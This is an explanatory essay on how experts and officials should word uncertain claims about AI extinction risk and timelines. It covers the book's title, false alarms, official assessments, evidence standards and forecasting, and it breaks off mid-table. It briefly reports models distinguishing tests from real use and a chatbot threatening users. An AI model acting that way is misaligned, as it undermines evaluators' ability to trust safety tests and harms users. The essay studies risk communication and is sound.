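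The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence, and a 99% chance that everyone dies if they do, could use it honestly even though they put the overall chance of extinction at about 50%. The title also gives no date, so it can't fail the way *AI 2027* seemed to when people read its title as a deadline.

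But the title gives no probability. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, says the title isn't meant to convey "complete certitude". It compares the title to a warning someone would give a friend who is lifting a vial of poison, when nobody would stop to mention that some people survive poisoning.

The comparison justifies brevity more than confidence. People have been poisoned many times, so the friend already knows why the warning is likely to be true. But nobody has built a superintelligence, so readers can't supply the missing evidence themselves.

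Still, the title doesn't exaggerate Yudkowsky's own view by much. The New York Times (2025), in *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, reports that he once put the chance of AI killing the paper's reporter at 99.5%. In his *Book Review*, Mowshowitz suggests changing the title to "If anyone builds it, everyone (probably) dies". This suits Mowshowitz, who is less sure, but "probably" would understate Yudkowsky's belief, and "almost certainly" would be closer.

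### Confidence, omission and emphasis

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described why scientists are tempted to leave out their doubts. Scientists are bound to tell the whole truth, with every caveat, but they also want to prevent a disaster. That requires public support and therefore press coverage, and journalists prefer frightening scenarios and simple statements. Schneider said that each scientist must find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and that he hoped this meant being both. Critics have often quoted him without the last part, as if he had recommended exaggeration.

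Robert Keohane, Melissa Lane and Michael Oppenheimer proposed five principles for such cases in 2014. Scientists should be honest, be precise, give their audience relevant information, explain how they reached their conclusions, and specify how uncertain those conclusions are. They may have to trade some of these principles off against each other.

Their main example was the IPCC's 2007 projection that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from the ice sheets, because scientists couldn't yet model it well. The IPCC disclosed this, but anyone who remembered only the numbers would have underestimated the danger.

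By these standards, the same sentence can be honest from one speaker and misleading from another. Each percentage below is the speaker's own estimate of the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone.

| She believes | She says | What she is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | Stating a confident belief confidently |
| 25% | "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | Omitting doubts she has |
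| 1% | "There is a 1% chance that everyone dies, which is far too high" | Stressing an unlikely danger because it is grave |
| 99% | "AI might help terrorists" | Hiding her main belief behind a milder one |

A speaker who is 99% sure of an AI catastrophe and says so is being honest, even if she is wrong. Her confidence may be unjustified, but softening the claim wouldn't fix that and would misrepresent her belief. She owes her audience the reasoning behind the 99%, so that they can judge it.

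The speaker who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% has no such defence. She may think that an unqualified claim will save lives, but she is making her listeners' decision for them by giving them a belief she doesn't hold. Soares makes a similar complaint about people who talk only of terrorists. They may say nothing false, but an official who hears them will misunderstand what they fear.

Stressing an unlikely danger is honest if the speaker makes clear that it is unlikely. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is a good reason to discuss it at length. But describing the deaths vividly makes them seem more probable, so the speaker should state the 1% chance in the same sentence.

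### Does urgent action require certainty?

Yudkowsky told Semafor that sounding alarmist might put some people off, but that someone must eventually say what is happening and see how the world responds (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*).

One writer started an online exchange about whether AI safety advocates are "crying wolf". The writer had publicly asked for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since failed, and received none that qualified. But the writer thought the accusation would be fair if no AI able to overpower humanity appeared within ten years. The writer therefore wanted forecasters to emphasise their uncertainty, and campaigners to present their policies as protection against a possible catastrophe rather than a certain one.

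A commenter replied that urgent political action is very hard to get if every statement is hedged. He thought overconfident campaigners would lose credibility with technical people but not with the public or policymakers. He puts the chance of doom at about 90% and states that number because many people seem willing to gamble on a 10% chance of extinction, but very few on a 90% chance.

The commenter believes the 90% figure, so he is right to state it. But his argument about what moves people doesn't bear on whether the figure is true, and it would give someone who believes 10% the same reason to say 90%. He also seems too relaxed about credibility. Krishnan, the White House adviser who reportedly felt cheated by AI 2027, is the sort of reader whose trust the commenter expected to survive. And hedged warnings do sometimes influence governments, as the 1951 warning about Yugoslavia did.

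Soares made a more useful suggestion in the discussion of his own post. He thinks that when an official asks how bad things look, some experts start weighing whether the risk is 25% or 90% and convey only doubt. But they may be quite sure that it's reckless to build superintelligence with so little idea of how it works, and they could say that first.

An engineer who thinks a bridge has somewhere between a 25% and a 90% chance of collapse can say without hedging that people shouldn't drive over it, because the advice is the same anywhere in that range. But another participant, whose own estimate of the risk from AI was nearer 25%, objected to saying "this should stop" with the same confidence, because some ways of stopping AI could leave the world worse off. He compared people who say it to the Iranian leftists who were sure that the Shah's regime had to end, and were right in some sense,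 but had not considered the different ways it could end. Closing a bridge is simple, but anyone who calls for a worldwide halt to AI needs evidence about what the halt would do as well as about the danger.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, makes a similar argument about dates. She thinks the risk of catastrophe has been too high and too close for at least two years, and that most new timelines don't change what anyone should do. In her view, a pause in developing the most powerful models would make sense whether the danger is two years away or ten. She also thinks debates about dates frighten newcomers, invite quibbles and lead people to give up good projects that would not peak until 2029.

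Someone who disagreed with Elmore pointed out that many powerful people don't yet believe that very capable AI is coming this decade, and that forecasts supported by evidence have helped to persuade some of them, including people in governments. Elmore doubted that timelines persuade such people well. She is right that a plan that works for any date doesn't need a precise one. But a pause also has downsides, and their size depends partly on how long it must last and on how likely the catastrophe is. Her argument supports talking less about dates, which is different from talking about them more confidently. The writer who had urged campaigners to admit more uncertainty also suggested forecasting less and planning more for very capable AI to arrive early.

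### Critics who share the concern

Many of the book's critics also fear AI. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, set out his view in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. MacAskill puts the risk at 1% to 10%. He calls a range of 1% to 40%, which covers several other researchers' estimates, "high, but not extremely high". He favours doing many things that each help a bit, including measures to slow AI down at the crucial stage.

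MacAskill fears that readers will decide that only a ban lasting decades could save them, see that it won't happen, and give up. He recalls trying to interest someone rich enough to double the charitable funding for AI safety. This person took the danger very seriously but thought that "AI safety" meant stopping AI, and was annoyed because that seemed like a dumb idea. MacAskill guesses that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was largely responsible for this impression. His anecdote is no better evidence than Soares's story about a dinner, and he says he is agnostic about whether the book's message does good overall. He adds that fear of discouraging people doesn't justify misleading them about one's views.

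Some commenters answered that MacAskill's easier measures wouldn't keep anyone alive. In the LessWrong copy of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one asked why those measures couldn't include proposing a plan that would actually work. If ten measures each cut the remaining risk by a tenth, together they would leave about 35% of the original risk, turning a 5% risk into less than 2% and a 99% risk into about 35%. Someone who puts the risk at 99% should want these measures as much as MacAskill does, if they work. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether modest measures work at all, and expressing more certainty about doom can't settle that.

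Shlegeris complained in the same discussion that the book puts its strongest claim first, although much weaker claims would support most of the decisions that matter. Bensinger agreed that critics were entitled to attack the claim the book stresses, but he thought reviewers should also tell readers how much of the book they agreed with.

MacAskill wrote in his review that the risk of AI takeover was "enormously important". Bensinger wasn't sure what this meant, and thought it might be a polite way to describe a 1 in 10,000 risk. Shlegeris took MacAskill to mean something like 5%, which is 500 times higher. Both readers know the field well, and MacAskill had tried to convey serious concern. A number in the review would probably have prevented the misunderstanding.

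Shlegeris recommends the book to the general public in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, but also says that it didn't persuade him of its thesis. This is honest because he says both together, whereas a cover quote with only the recommendation would leave out his doubts.

### Can a listener tell conviction from evidence?

Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also worries about superintelligence, but she finds Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". They argue that AI will have alien goals partly because engineers grow modern systems through training instead of designing them by hand, but Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that engineers *would* design them. She also objects that they barely defend the idea that AI will leap suddenly from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky has replied that his case doesn't depend on such a leap.

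A conclusion can survive a change in the evidence because it never rested on that evidence. If so, the authors should defend the general argument and not offer modern training methods as support. Otherwise, readers can't learn much from how sure they are. Suppose 10 of 100 experts would be certain of catastrophe whatever the evidence showed. The public would learn nothing from hearing 10 experts say "everyone dies", because it would hear the same in a safe world, but it would learn a good deal from hearing 60. Television and bestseller lists make the true number hard to judge, because the most confident experts appear most often. Players who never learned the results in the weight-guessing game described earlier also put more faith in confident advisers.

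Readers can learn more from an argument's structure than from its tone. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) considers the doom thesis unproven. If a catastrophe required unfavourable answers to three unrelated questions, someone would have to be about 99.8% sure of each answer to be 99.5% sure of the catastrophe. Someone 80% sure of each should be only about 51% sure of it.

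Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that their argument is a chain of this sort. In AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they call loss of control over superhuman AI the default outcome and an "easy call", even though much else about the future is hard to predict. If many routes lead to the same outcome, doubts about any single route hardly matter. Whether 99.5% is reasonable therefore depends on which parts of their case have alternatives.

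### What a false alarm costs

Confident predictions of disaster have a poor record. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) cites Malthus on population, the millennium bug, and Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The millennium bug is a doubtful example, since programmers spent years fixing it. The reviewer also warns that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger and still be right.

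False alarms can do direct harm. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, recalls that fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people. He thinks a truly serious worldwide response would have been orders of magnitude worse. So a campaigner who exaggerates a warning risks more than wasting a little money if it turns out to be wrong.

A confident false alarm also makes people less likely to believe the next warning. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be a good judge or an alarmist. Disaster follows 95% of the time when a good judge says 95%, but only 20% of the time when an alarmist does. If the forecaster says 95% and nothing happens, the listener should cut the chance that she is a good judge from 50% to about 6%. Now suppose she had said 20% instead. Disaster follows that forecast 20% of the time when it comes from a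 good judge and 4% of the time when it comes from an alarmist. If nothing happened, the chance that she is a good judge should fall only to about 45%.

The claim in the book's title can't be tested this way until somebody builds a superintelligence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object to arguments for catastrophe on roughly these grounds, though they run an AI company and have an interest in the outcome. The claim is falsifiable in principle, because someone could build a superintelligence and everyone could survive. But the people making it want to prevent that experiment. They could partly answer the objection by naming things they expect to see first in weaker systems, and whose absence would make them less sure.

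### Confident reassurance

People who are sure that AI is safe should meet the same standards. Reason's headline, "Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You", is unqualified. The reviewer demands extraordinary evidence from Yudkowsky and Soares and finds only thought experiments and unexamined premises. That may be a fair objection to a 99.5% probability of doom, but even if the argument for near-certain doom fails, there could still be a 10% risk, which the headline rules out. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025) is equally unqualified. If the writer believes it, he is being honest, and like Yudkowsky he owes readers his reasons.

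Leaving out doubt can matter more when reassuring people than when warning them. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the harm from delaying AI to prevent it, delay is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.1%. Someone who is 95% sure of catastrophe can call it certain without changing that decision. But someone who is 95% sure of safety and says that everything will be fine leaves out a 5% risk, 50 times the threshold. People who expect AI to cure diseases soon may think delay is much more harmful. If the catastrophe were only ten times as bad as the delay, the threshold would be 10%, and a 5% risk would be worth taking.

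Alexander gives the early weeks of COVID-19 as an example of harmful reassurance. While the virus was still confined to China, journalists called fears of a pandemic "speculative" or said there was "no evidence" for them, and the United States was unprepared when the virus arrived. Both phrases sound like scientific caution, but in practice they discouraged people from preparing.

People can also make a survey sound more reassuring than it is. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* accepts that people who expect AGI soon will lose some credibility, but thinks the sceptical case is overconfident too. That case relies partly on a finding that 76% of experts consider current methods unlikely to lead to AGI. The commenter points out that most of those experts could still see a 10% or greater chance that current methods will get there.

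Marcus flatly ruled out AGI arriving during Trump's second term when he dismissed AI 2027, but he was more careful about the book. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he advises "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." This is sensible, but it could apply to a 1% risk or a 30% one, and a government might reasonably treat those very differently.

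## Does stated uncertainty lead governments to prepare or to wait?

Officials have to decide what to do this year even if nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord describes two mistakes he thinks are common in policy. One is to believe whichever plausible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up. Ord warns that by then only crude responses may remain.

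Ord expects many ministers to make the first mistake, but he gives no examples, and a conscientious official could make it without noticing. He splits Kokotajlo's earlier forecast of top-expert-level AI by American presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later ones. An official who prepares only for the next term because it is the most likely seems to be following the forecast, yet by that forecast she has a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong term.

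### Four futures and no odds

The wording of official assessments can make these mistakes easier or harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety, presents four scenarios for 2030 developed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
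|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can't robustly learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

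Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible, but they give no probabilities and say that experts don't agree on which is most likely. "Plausible" could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance, so a minister can accurately cite the first row to justify waiting or the last row to justify acting.

The assessment does include some estimates relevant to the last row. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Suppose a safeguard is useful only if progress speeds up this much, and is worth its price only if the chance of that is above 10%. Then only the experts' estimate would justify buying it. A minister would know that her decision depended on which group she believed, though she would still have to choose between them.

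Without such numbers, she can safely choose only measures that would help in all four scenarios, such as hiring people who can test AI systems. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, though they call planning for several scenarios "essential". They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

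A conditional forecast can also go out of date while remaining technically correct. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes 80% of the time, and that this length was doubling every seven months. At that pace it would reach three hours in about 18 months, around the middle of 2027. METR's measurement passed three hours in May 2026, so an official who planned around the assessment would have had about a year less than she expected. The assessment's figure and METR's may not be strictly comparable, and the forecast applied only if the trend continued.

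The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. It adds that if this continues, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Starting from three-hour tasks in May 2026, AI would reach tasks that take a 40-hour working week in about August 2027 at the faster pace and July 2028 at the slower one. A legislature might pass a law between those dates, so its members would want to know the range, which "soon" leaves out.

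The UN's AI panel could adopt a scale of likelihood phrases like the IPCC's. The executive summary of its preliminary report has no such scale and doesn't grade its findings by confidence. It says that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but readers can't tell whether "may" means 1% or 50%. It then says, without hedging, that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking.

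According to its disclaimer, the report represents a "broad consensus" and no member is expected to endorse every point, but it doesn't show which findings the panel's 40 members disputed. The short schedule may partly explain this omission, since a speaker at the launch briefing said the report took about a month and a half to write, according to a United Nations transcript. Members could use the first comprehensive report, due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), to state how sure they are of each finding.

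UN News (2026) quotes the UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, telling governments without hedging, "do not wait". He argued that the further AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments will have in the outcome. That could be true whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2045, so he didn't need to settle the date first. But a minister can't tell from "do not wait" which measures to take.

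### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

In RAND's review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power and investment fairly robust signals, and specific dates weak ones. They recommend treating forecasts of AGI as defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. Planners work out a response without waiting to agree on how likely the war is.

They recommend different timing for different kinds of policy. Governments should build up technical expertise now, whenever they expect transformative AI to arrive. Safety and security rules should respond to what AI has been shown to do in tests, before anyone sells it, and should assume that the shorter plausible timelines are right. Help for workers who lose their jobs can wait until effects on employment are visible, but governments should start setting up the programmes early because this takes years.

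They also suggest *triggers*, observable events that would make a government reconsider its plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. A minister who adopts such a trigger can wait without making Ord's second mistake, because she has decided in advance what would end the wait.

The weak point is that somebody has to notice when a trigger has been reached, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the companies hold the best data on how much AI contributes to AI research. The triggers also lead only to a reassessment, not a particular action, so a reluctant minister could respond to each one by ordering another study. And if automation rose from 10% to 50% in six months, a government that needs two years to pass a law would act too late. Sarma and colleagues concede that waiting to observe such changes may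 be unrealistic if AGI arrives in the late 2020s.

### "Cannot rule out" as an instruction

AI companies have a more automatic way to act under uncertainty. Several have published rules for which safeguards a model needs once it has a particular dangerous ability. Some apply the safeguards when their tests can't rule out the ability, without waiting for proof that the model has it.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. The company said it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for previous models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could do this, but because of the uncertainty it added filters against dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model. Bengio and colleagues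 report that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year for similar reasons.

OpenAI applied stricter controls to its unreleased model Astra 25 days before it announced that the model had reached the "critical" level in the company's own safety rules. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached that level, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet the stricter controls. On 1 September, according to Axios, it named Astra its first model at the critical level for cyberattacks and said that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities.

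"Cannot rule out" is about as vague as "could" in a forecast, but it is definite in a rule because employees know what to do when it applies. An official can also learn something from the company's willingness to pay for safeguards, although a company may benefit from advertising that its model is powerful enough to be dangerous.

An obvious objection is that the rule can impose costly measures on weak evidence. A poor test can't rule anything out, so a company may restrict a harmless model only because it tested the model badly. Suppose a company measures whether its model helps novices with laboratory work, using a safe task that resembles making a weapon. One group of volunteers uses the model and another does without it, and 20% of the second group succeed. The company could follow either of two rules:

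- **Rule out danger:** apply safeguards unless the 95% range for the model's effect lies wholly below 10 percentage points.
- **Prove danger:** apply safeguards only if that range lies wholly above zero.

The table shows roughly how often each rule would lead to safeguards, for a model that gives no help and for one that doubles the success rate to 40%.

| Rule | Volunteers per group | Safeguards on the harmless model | Safeguards on the dangerous model |
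|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out danger | 20 | 87% | over 99% |
| Rule out danger | 200 | 29% | over 99% |
| Prove danger | 20 | 3% | 33% |
| Prove danger | 200 | 3% | 99% |

With 20 volunteers per group, the objection is correct, because the company would nearly always restrict the harmless model. But if it demanded proof of danger from the same small test, it would release the dangerous model without safeguards two-thirds of the time. With 200 volunteers, both rules work much better. The first rule also gives the company a reason to pay for the larger test, since it bears the cost of unnecessary safeguards, whereas the second gives a company that wants to avoid safeguards a reason to run a small one.

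Larger tests may not always solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe. If companies stop trusting their tests, they may never be able to rule out danger, and temporary precautions could become permanent.

How much this matters depends on how burdensome the safeguard is. In a paper from early 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that filters of this general kind needed about 24% more computation and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. That is a fairly small burden for guarding against a small chance of helping a terrorist. Limiting a model's cyber abilities to a few testers does more harm, because a hospital can't use them to find security flaws in its own network. Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed rules can cripple defensive uses of AI,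 so a company should be surer of the danger before restricting access than before adding a filter.

### How much evidence should a government demand?

Governments often ask for proof of danger before they act. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he wrote that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had already complained to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements as examples of a standard of evidence that can be set too high.

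They argue that the available evidence is skewed towards some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and others leave no trace until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of that record.

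Casper and colleagues also print three calls for more evidence and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from the 2024 letter about SB 1047. Their similarity shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that the letter was wrong. People who doubted dangers that turned out to be imaginary probably said much the same thing, and a fair comparison would include them.

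Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of AI regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what companies may do with AI, such as by banning a type of model, while *process* regulation governs how they do it, such as by requiring them to register large models, assess risks and report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

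Suppose a ban would cost $40 billion and prevent a possible loss of $100 billion, and the risk of that loss is equally likely to be 60% or zero. The average risk is 30%, so the ban costs more than the $30 billion it is expected to save. But if a $2 billion reporting scheme would show which risk is correct, the government could ban only when necessary. Its expected cost would then be $22 billion, which is $2 billion for the scheme plus half of the $40 billion. Even if the scheme had only a 50% chance of reporting in time, the expected cost would be $27 billion. A government that waits without trying to find out still expects to lose $30 billion.

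Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and documented procedures for shutting a system down. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of these in full and five in part, while Britain had only one, a government institute that studies AI risks. They add that without such rules, companies have a reason not to record dangers, because lawyers can use the records against them in court.

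*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, is the best-known case for evidence-based policy. They ask for a high standard of evidence only when a policy is "highly committal". Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 had industry ties that the article didn't disclose, which is a reason to read it carefully but doesn't refute its argument. Sarma and colleagues, who have no obvious reason to favour the industry, raise similar concerns that regulating too early can help large companies that can afford to comply, hinder people who share models openly, and discourage research, a loss nobody can count because the research never took place.

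The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want registers and incident reports, although Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani and his co-authors give regulators no particular role in producing them. They still disagree, mostly about who should bear the burden while the evidence comes in. Casper and colleagues call the cost of a mistaken registration requirement "practically negligible". That seems right for filling in a form, but an independent assessment of every large model would cost more. Casper and colleagues defend requiring such assessments partly by noting that leading companies have already promised similar practices.

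California later took roughly the course that both sides could accept. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study the matter, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Uncertainty delayed the law by a year and changed its content, but the state did eventually prepare, and it is too early to know whether the delay was worthwhile.

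### Do official bodies choose the less alarming estimate?

Ministers may also receive advice that is already too reassuring. In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", preferring the less alarming estimate when they are unsure. Brysse and her colleagues blamed the scientific values of restraint and scepticism, which make dramatic conclusions seem less scientific and lead scientists to ask for more evidence before stating them.

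Observations of ice and sea level support this view well. In 2012, Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues found that the sea had been rising by about 3.2 millimetres a year, compared with the IPCC's central projection of about 2. Arctic sea ice had also shrunk faster than most models predicted. Another example is the IPCC's 2007 range for sea level, which left out acceleration in ice flow.

Temperature projections are evidence against a general bias towards understatement. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 old projections of global warming with observations and found that 10 matched, or 14 after correcting for differences between assumed and actual emissions. The IPCC has also overstated some changes. In 1990 it projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade, but the world has warmed by closer to 0.2°C per decade. In 2007 it said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which it later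 admitted was a mistake.

So scientists don't always choose the less alarming number. They seem most likely to underestimate a danger when they can't model an important process and so leave it out. In AI, the obvious candidate for such an omission is the feedback that would occur if AI sped up AI research. Bengio and colleagues say there is minimal empirical understanding of this feedback, but they include it as one driver of their fourth scenario. That is better than the IPCC's treatment of ice in 2007, though officials who remember only the forecast based on the seven-month trend will miss the feedback.

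The parallel with AI is also imperfect because forecasters can underestimate progress for reasons other than restraint. The assessment's seven-month doubling time was probably too long because evidence collection had to end in 2025, and a group unafraid of sounding dramatic would have had the same problem. Even so, 100 experts writing by consensus may settle on milder wording than most of them would choose alone. To find out, someone could ask the contributors for their private estimates before drafting begins and compare them with the published text.

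### Have forecasts changed any decisions?

Better wording would achieve little if officials ignored forecasts. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* comes close to claiming that they do. Its author, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, estimates that charitable funders in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He says the movement can point to cage-free hens and lives saved from malaria, but to very few decisions that a forecast demonstrably improved. He thinks forecasting feels productive because it is an enjoyable game.

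The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of its influence is confidential. He said the institute had informed AI companies' rules about dangerous abilities and advised senior American national security officials. In his most detailed public example, a charitable funder launched a grant programme for better AI tests partly because of the institute's 2022 tournament. He admitted that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream" he had for it. A member of the Swift Centre, another forecasting group, said the group was advising a British minister's team on a central policy.

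Outsiders can't check most of this. Even where officials asked for a forecast, they may have made the same decision they would have made without it. Prominent citations are easier to verify, and Bengio and colleagues cite the institute's forecasts, but a minister can read a cited forecast and do nothing. The critic's test is also hard for any kind of advice to pass, since few think tanks could prove that a particular report improved a particular law.

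An employee of Founders Pledge, a charity that funds forecasting, took a position between the two. He knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one. But most of the people he interviewed about a recent grant thought the forecasts were almost a by-product. They valued the work of producing them, which made colleagues ask precise questions and discover where they disagreed.

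Sarma and colleagues offer a reason why decision-makers have underused forecasts. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether her policy would change that chance. An estimate of how much a proposed safeguard would lower the risk would be more useful to her. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute says decision-makers often find such conditional forecasts the most helpful.

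A researcher who joined the discussion is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. Such a trial could give some officials a single date for an AI milestone and others a wide range, then test whether officials who see the range pick a convenient year or put off deciding, as Ord fears.

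## How should a conclusion about advanced AI be worded before the outcome is known?

Toby Ord thinks an adviser who gives officials a range of dates should make it very wide. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he forecasts when AI will be powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and will also be doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, or roughly from 2029 to 2126.

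### Ord's case for a wide range

Ord's first reason is that experts still disagree after years of argument. In February 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil's median forecast for the full automation of remote work was 2045. A forecaster who gives a narrow range has to believe that equally well-informed people have almost no chance of seeing the matter more clearly than she does. Ord points out that each of two equally good judges sees more clearly than the other about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody is in a good position to weigh all their evidence.

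His second reason is that most experts are very unsure themselves. Epoch AI collected the leading forecasts of transformative AI in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. In the same year Kokotajlo, Erdil and a third forecaster, Ajeya Cotra, answered the same question about remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability curves overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks simply mixing the three would be reasonable.

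The first reason is a strong objection to Amodei's "almost certainly", but it doesn't show how wide a range should be. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a rough idea. About half the variation in its forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement, so the mixture of all the forecasts would have a range only about 1.4 times as wide as a typical member's. Even that may be too wide if the members had already widened their ranges to allow for one another's views, since the mixture would then count the same disagreement twice.

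### Broad is not the same as cautious

Any probability that a forecaster gives to transformative AI arriving in the 2080s has to come from some other decade. If she spread her forecast evenly over the next century, she would give only 3% to the next three years. She might think such a wide range was modest and expressed no opinion, but she would be telling officials that early arrival is very unlikely.

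Ord spreads his probability unevenly over time, with about 10% on the first three years and about 20% on the first five. But he puts less on the near future than some people who expect AI to arrive late. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, ending in AI more competent than any human expert, at about 20%. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, two years later than Ord's median for transformative AI, yet he gives the next few years about twice the probability that Ord did. Their forecasts are for different milestones, and Ord may have raised his figure since, because he wrote several months before METR's report on Anthropic.

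If an emergency team is worth its cost only when the chance of advanced AI arriving before 2029 is above 15%, a minister would fund one based on Erdil's estimate but not based on Ord's.

Deferring to everybody can also throw evidence away. Suppose all researchers start from a 20% chance that some milestone will arrive by 2030. One of them studies how much AI speeds up work inside a company and raises her estimate to 50%. Another, who hasn't seen her data, studies the supply of chips and also ends up at 50%. Averaging their forecasts gives 50%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence should say 80%. Each piece multiplies the odds by four, so together they raise the odds from 1:4 to 4:1. If both researchers had read the same report instead, 50% would be right, so the person deferring to them needs to know why they believe what they do.

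Old forecasts cause a related problem. Ord notes that the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, and that AI researchers' forecasts became about 30% shorter between surveys in 2022 and 2023. A mixture that includes forecasts from 2023 may therefore include opinions that the forecasters no longer hold.

Ord could reply that nobody knows whose evidence is best, and he would often be right. A reasonable compromise is for a forecaster to widen her range when she can't explain why a colleague disagrees, and to keep it unchanged when she can see that the colleague is using an older measurement or forecasting a different milestone.

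People can often act sensibly without deciding exactly how wide the range of uncertainty should be. Mowshowitz advises making plans that survive either outcome in 2027, which requires only that neither outcome has a negligible probability. Patel says Kokotajlo and Erdil also agreed that the world needs a plan that makes sense under either of their estimates.

### Four headlines for one forecast

A forecaster can summarise the same range in ways that lead readers to very different conclusions. For example, Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast of top-expert-level AI, which he has since replaced, had a mode of 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, a median of 2030, and an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. Adding up Ord's breakdown by presidential term gives a 28% chance by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037.

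| Headline | What it conveys | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
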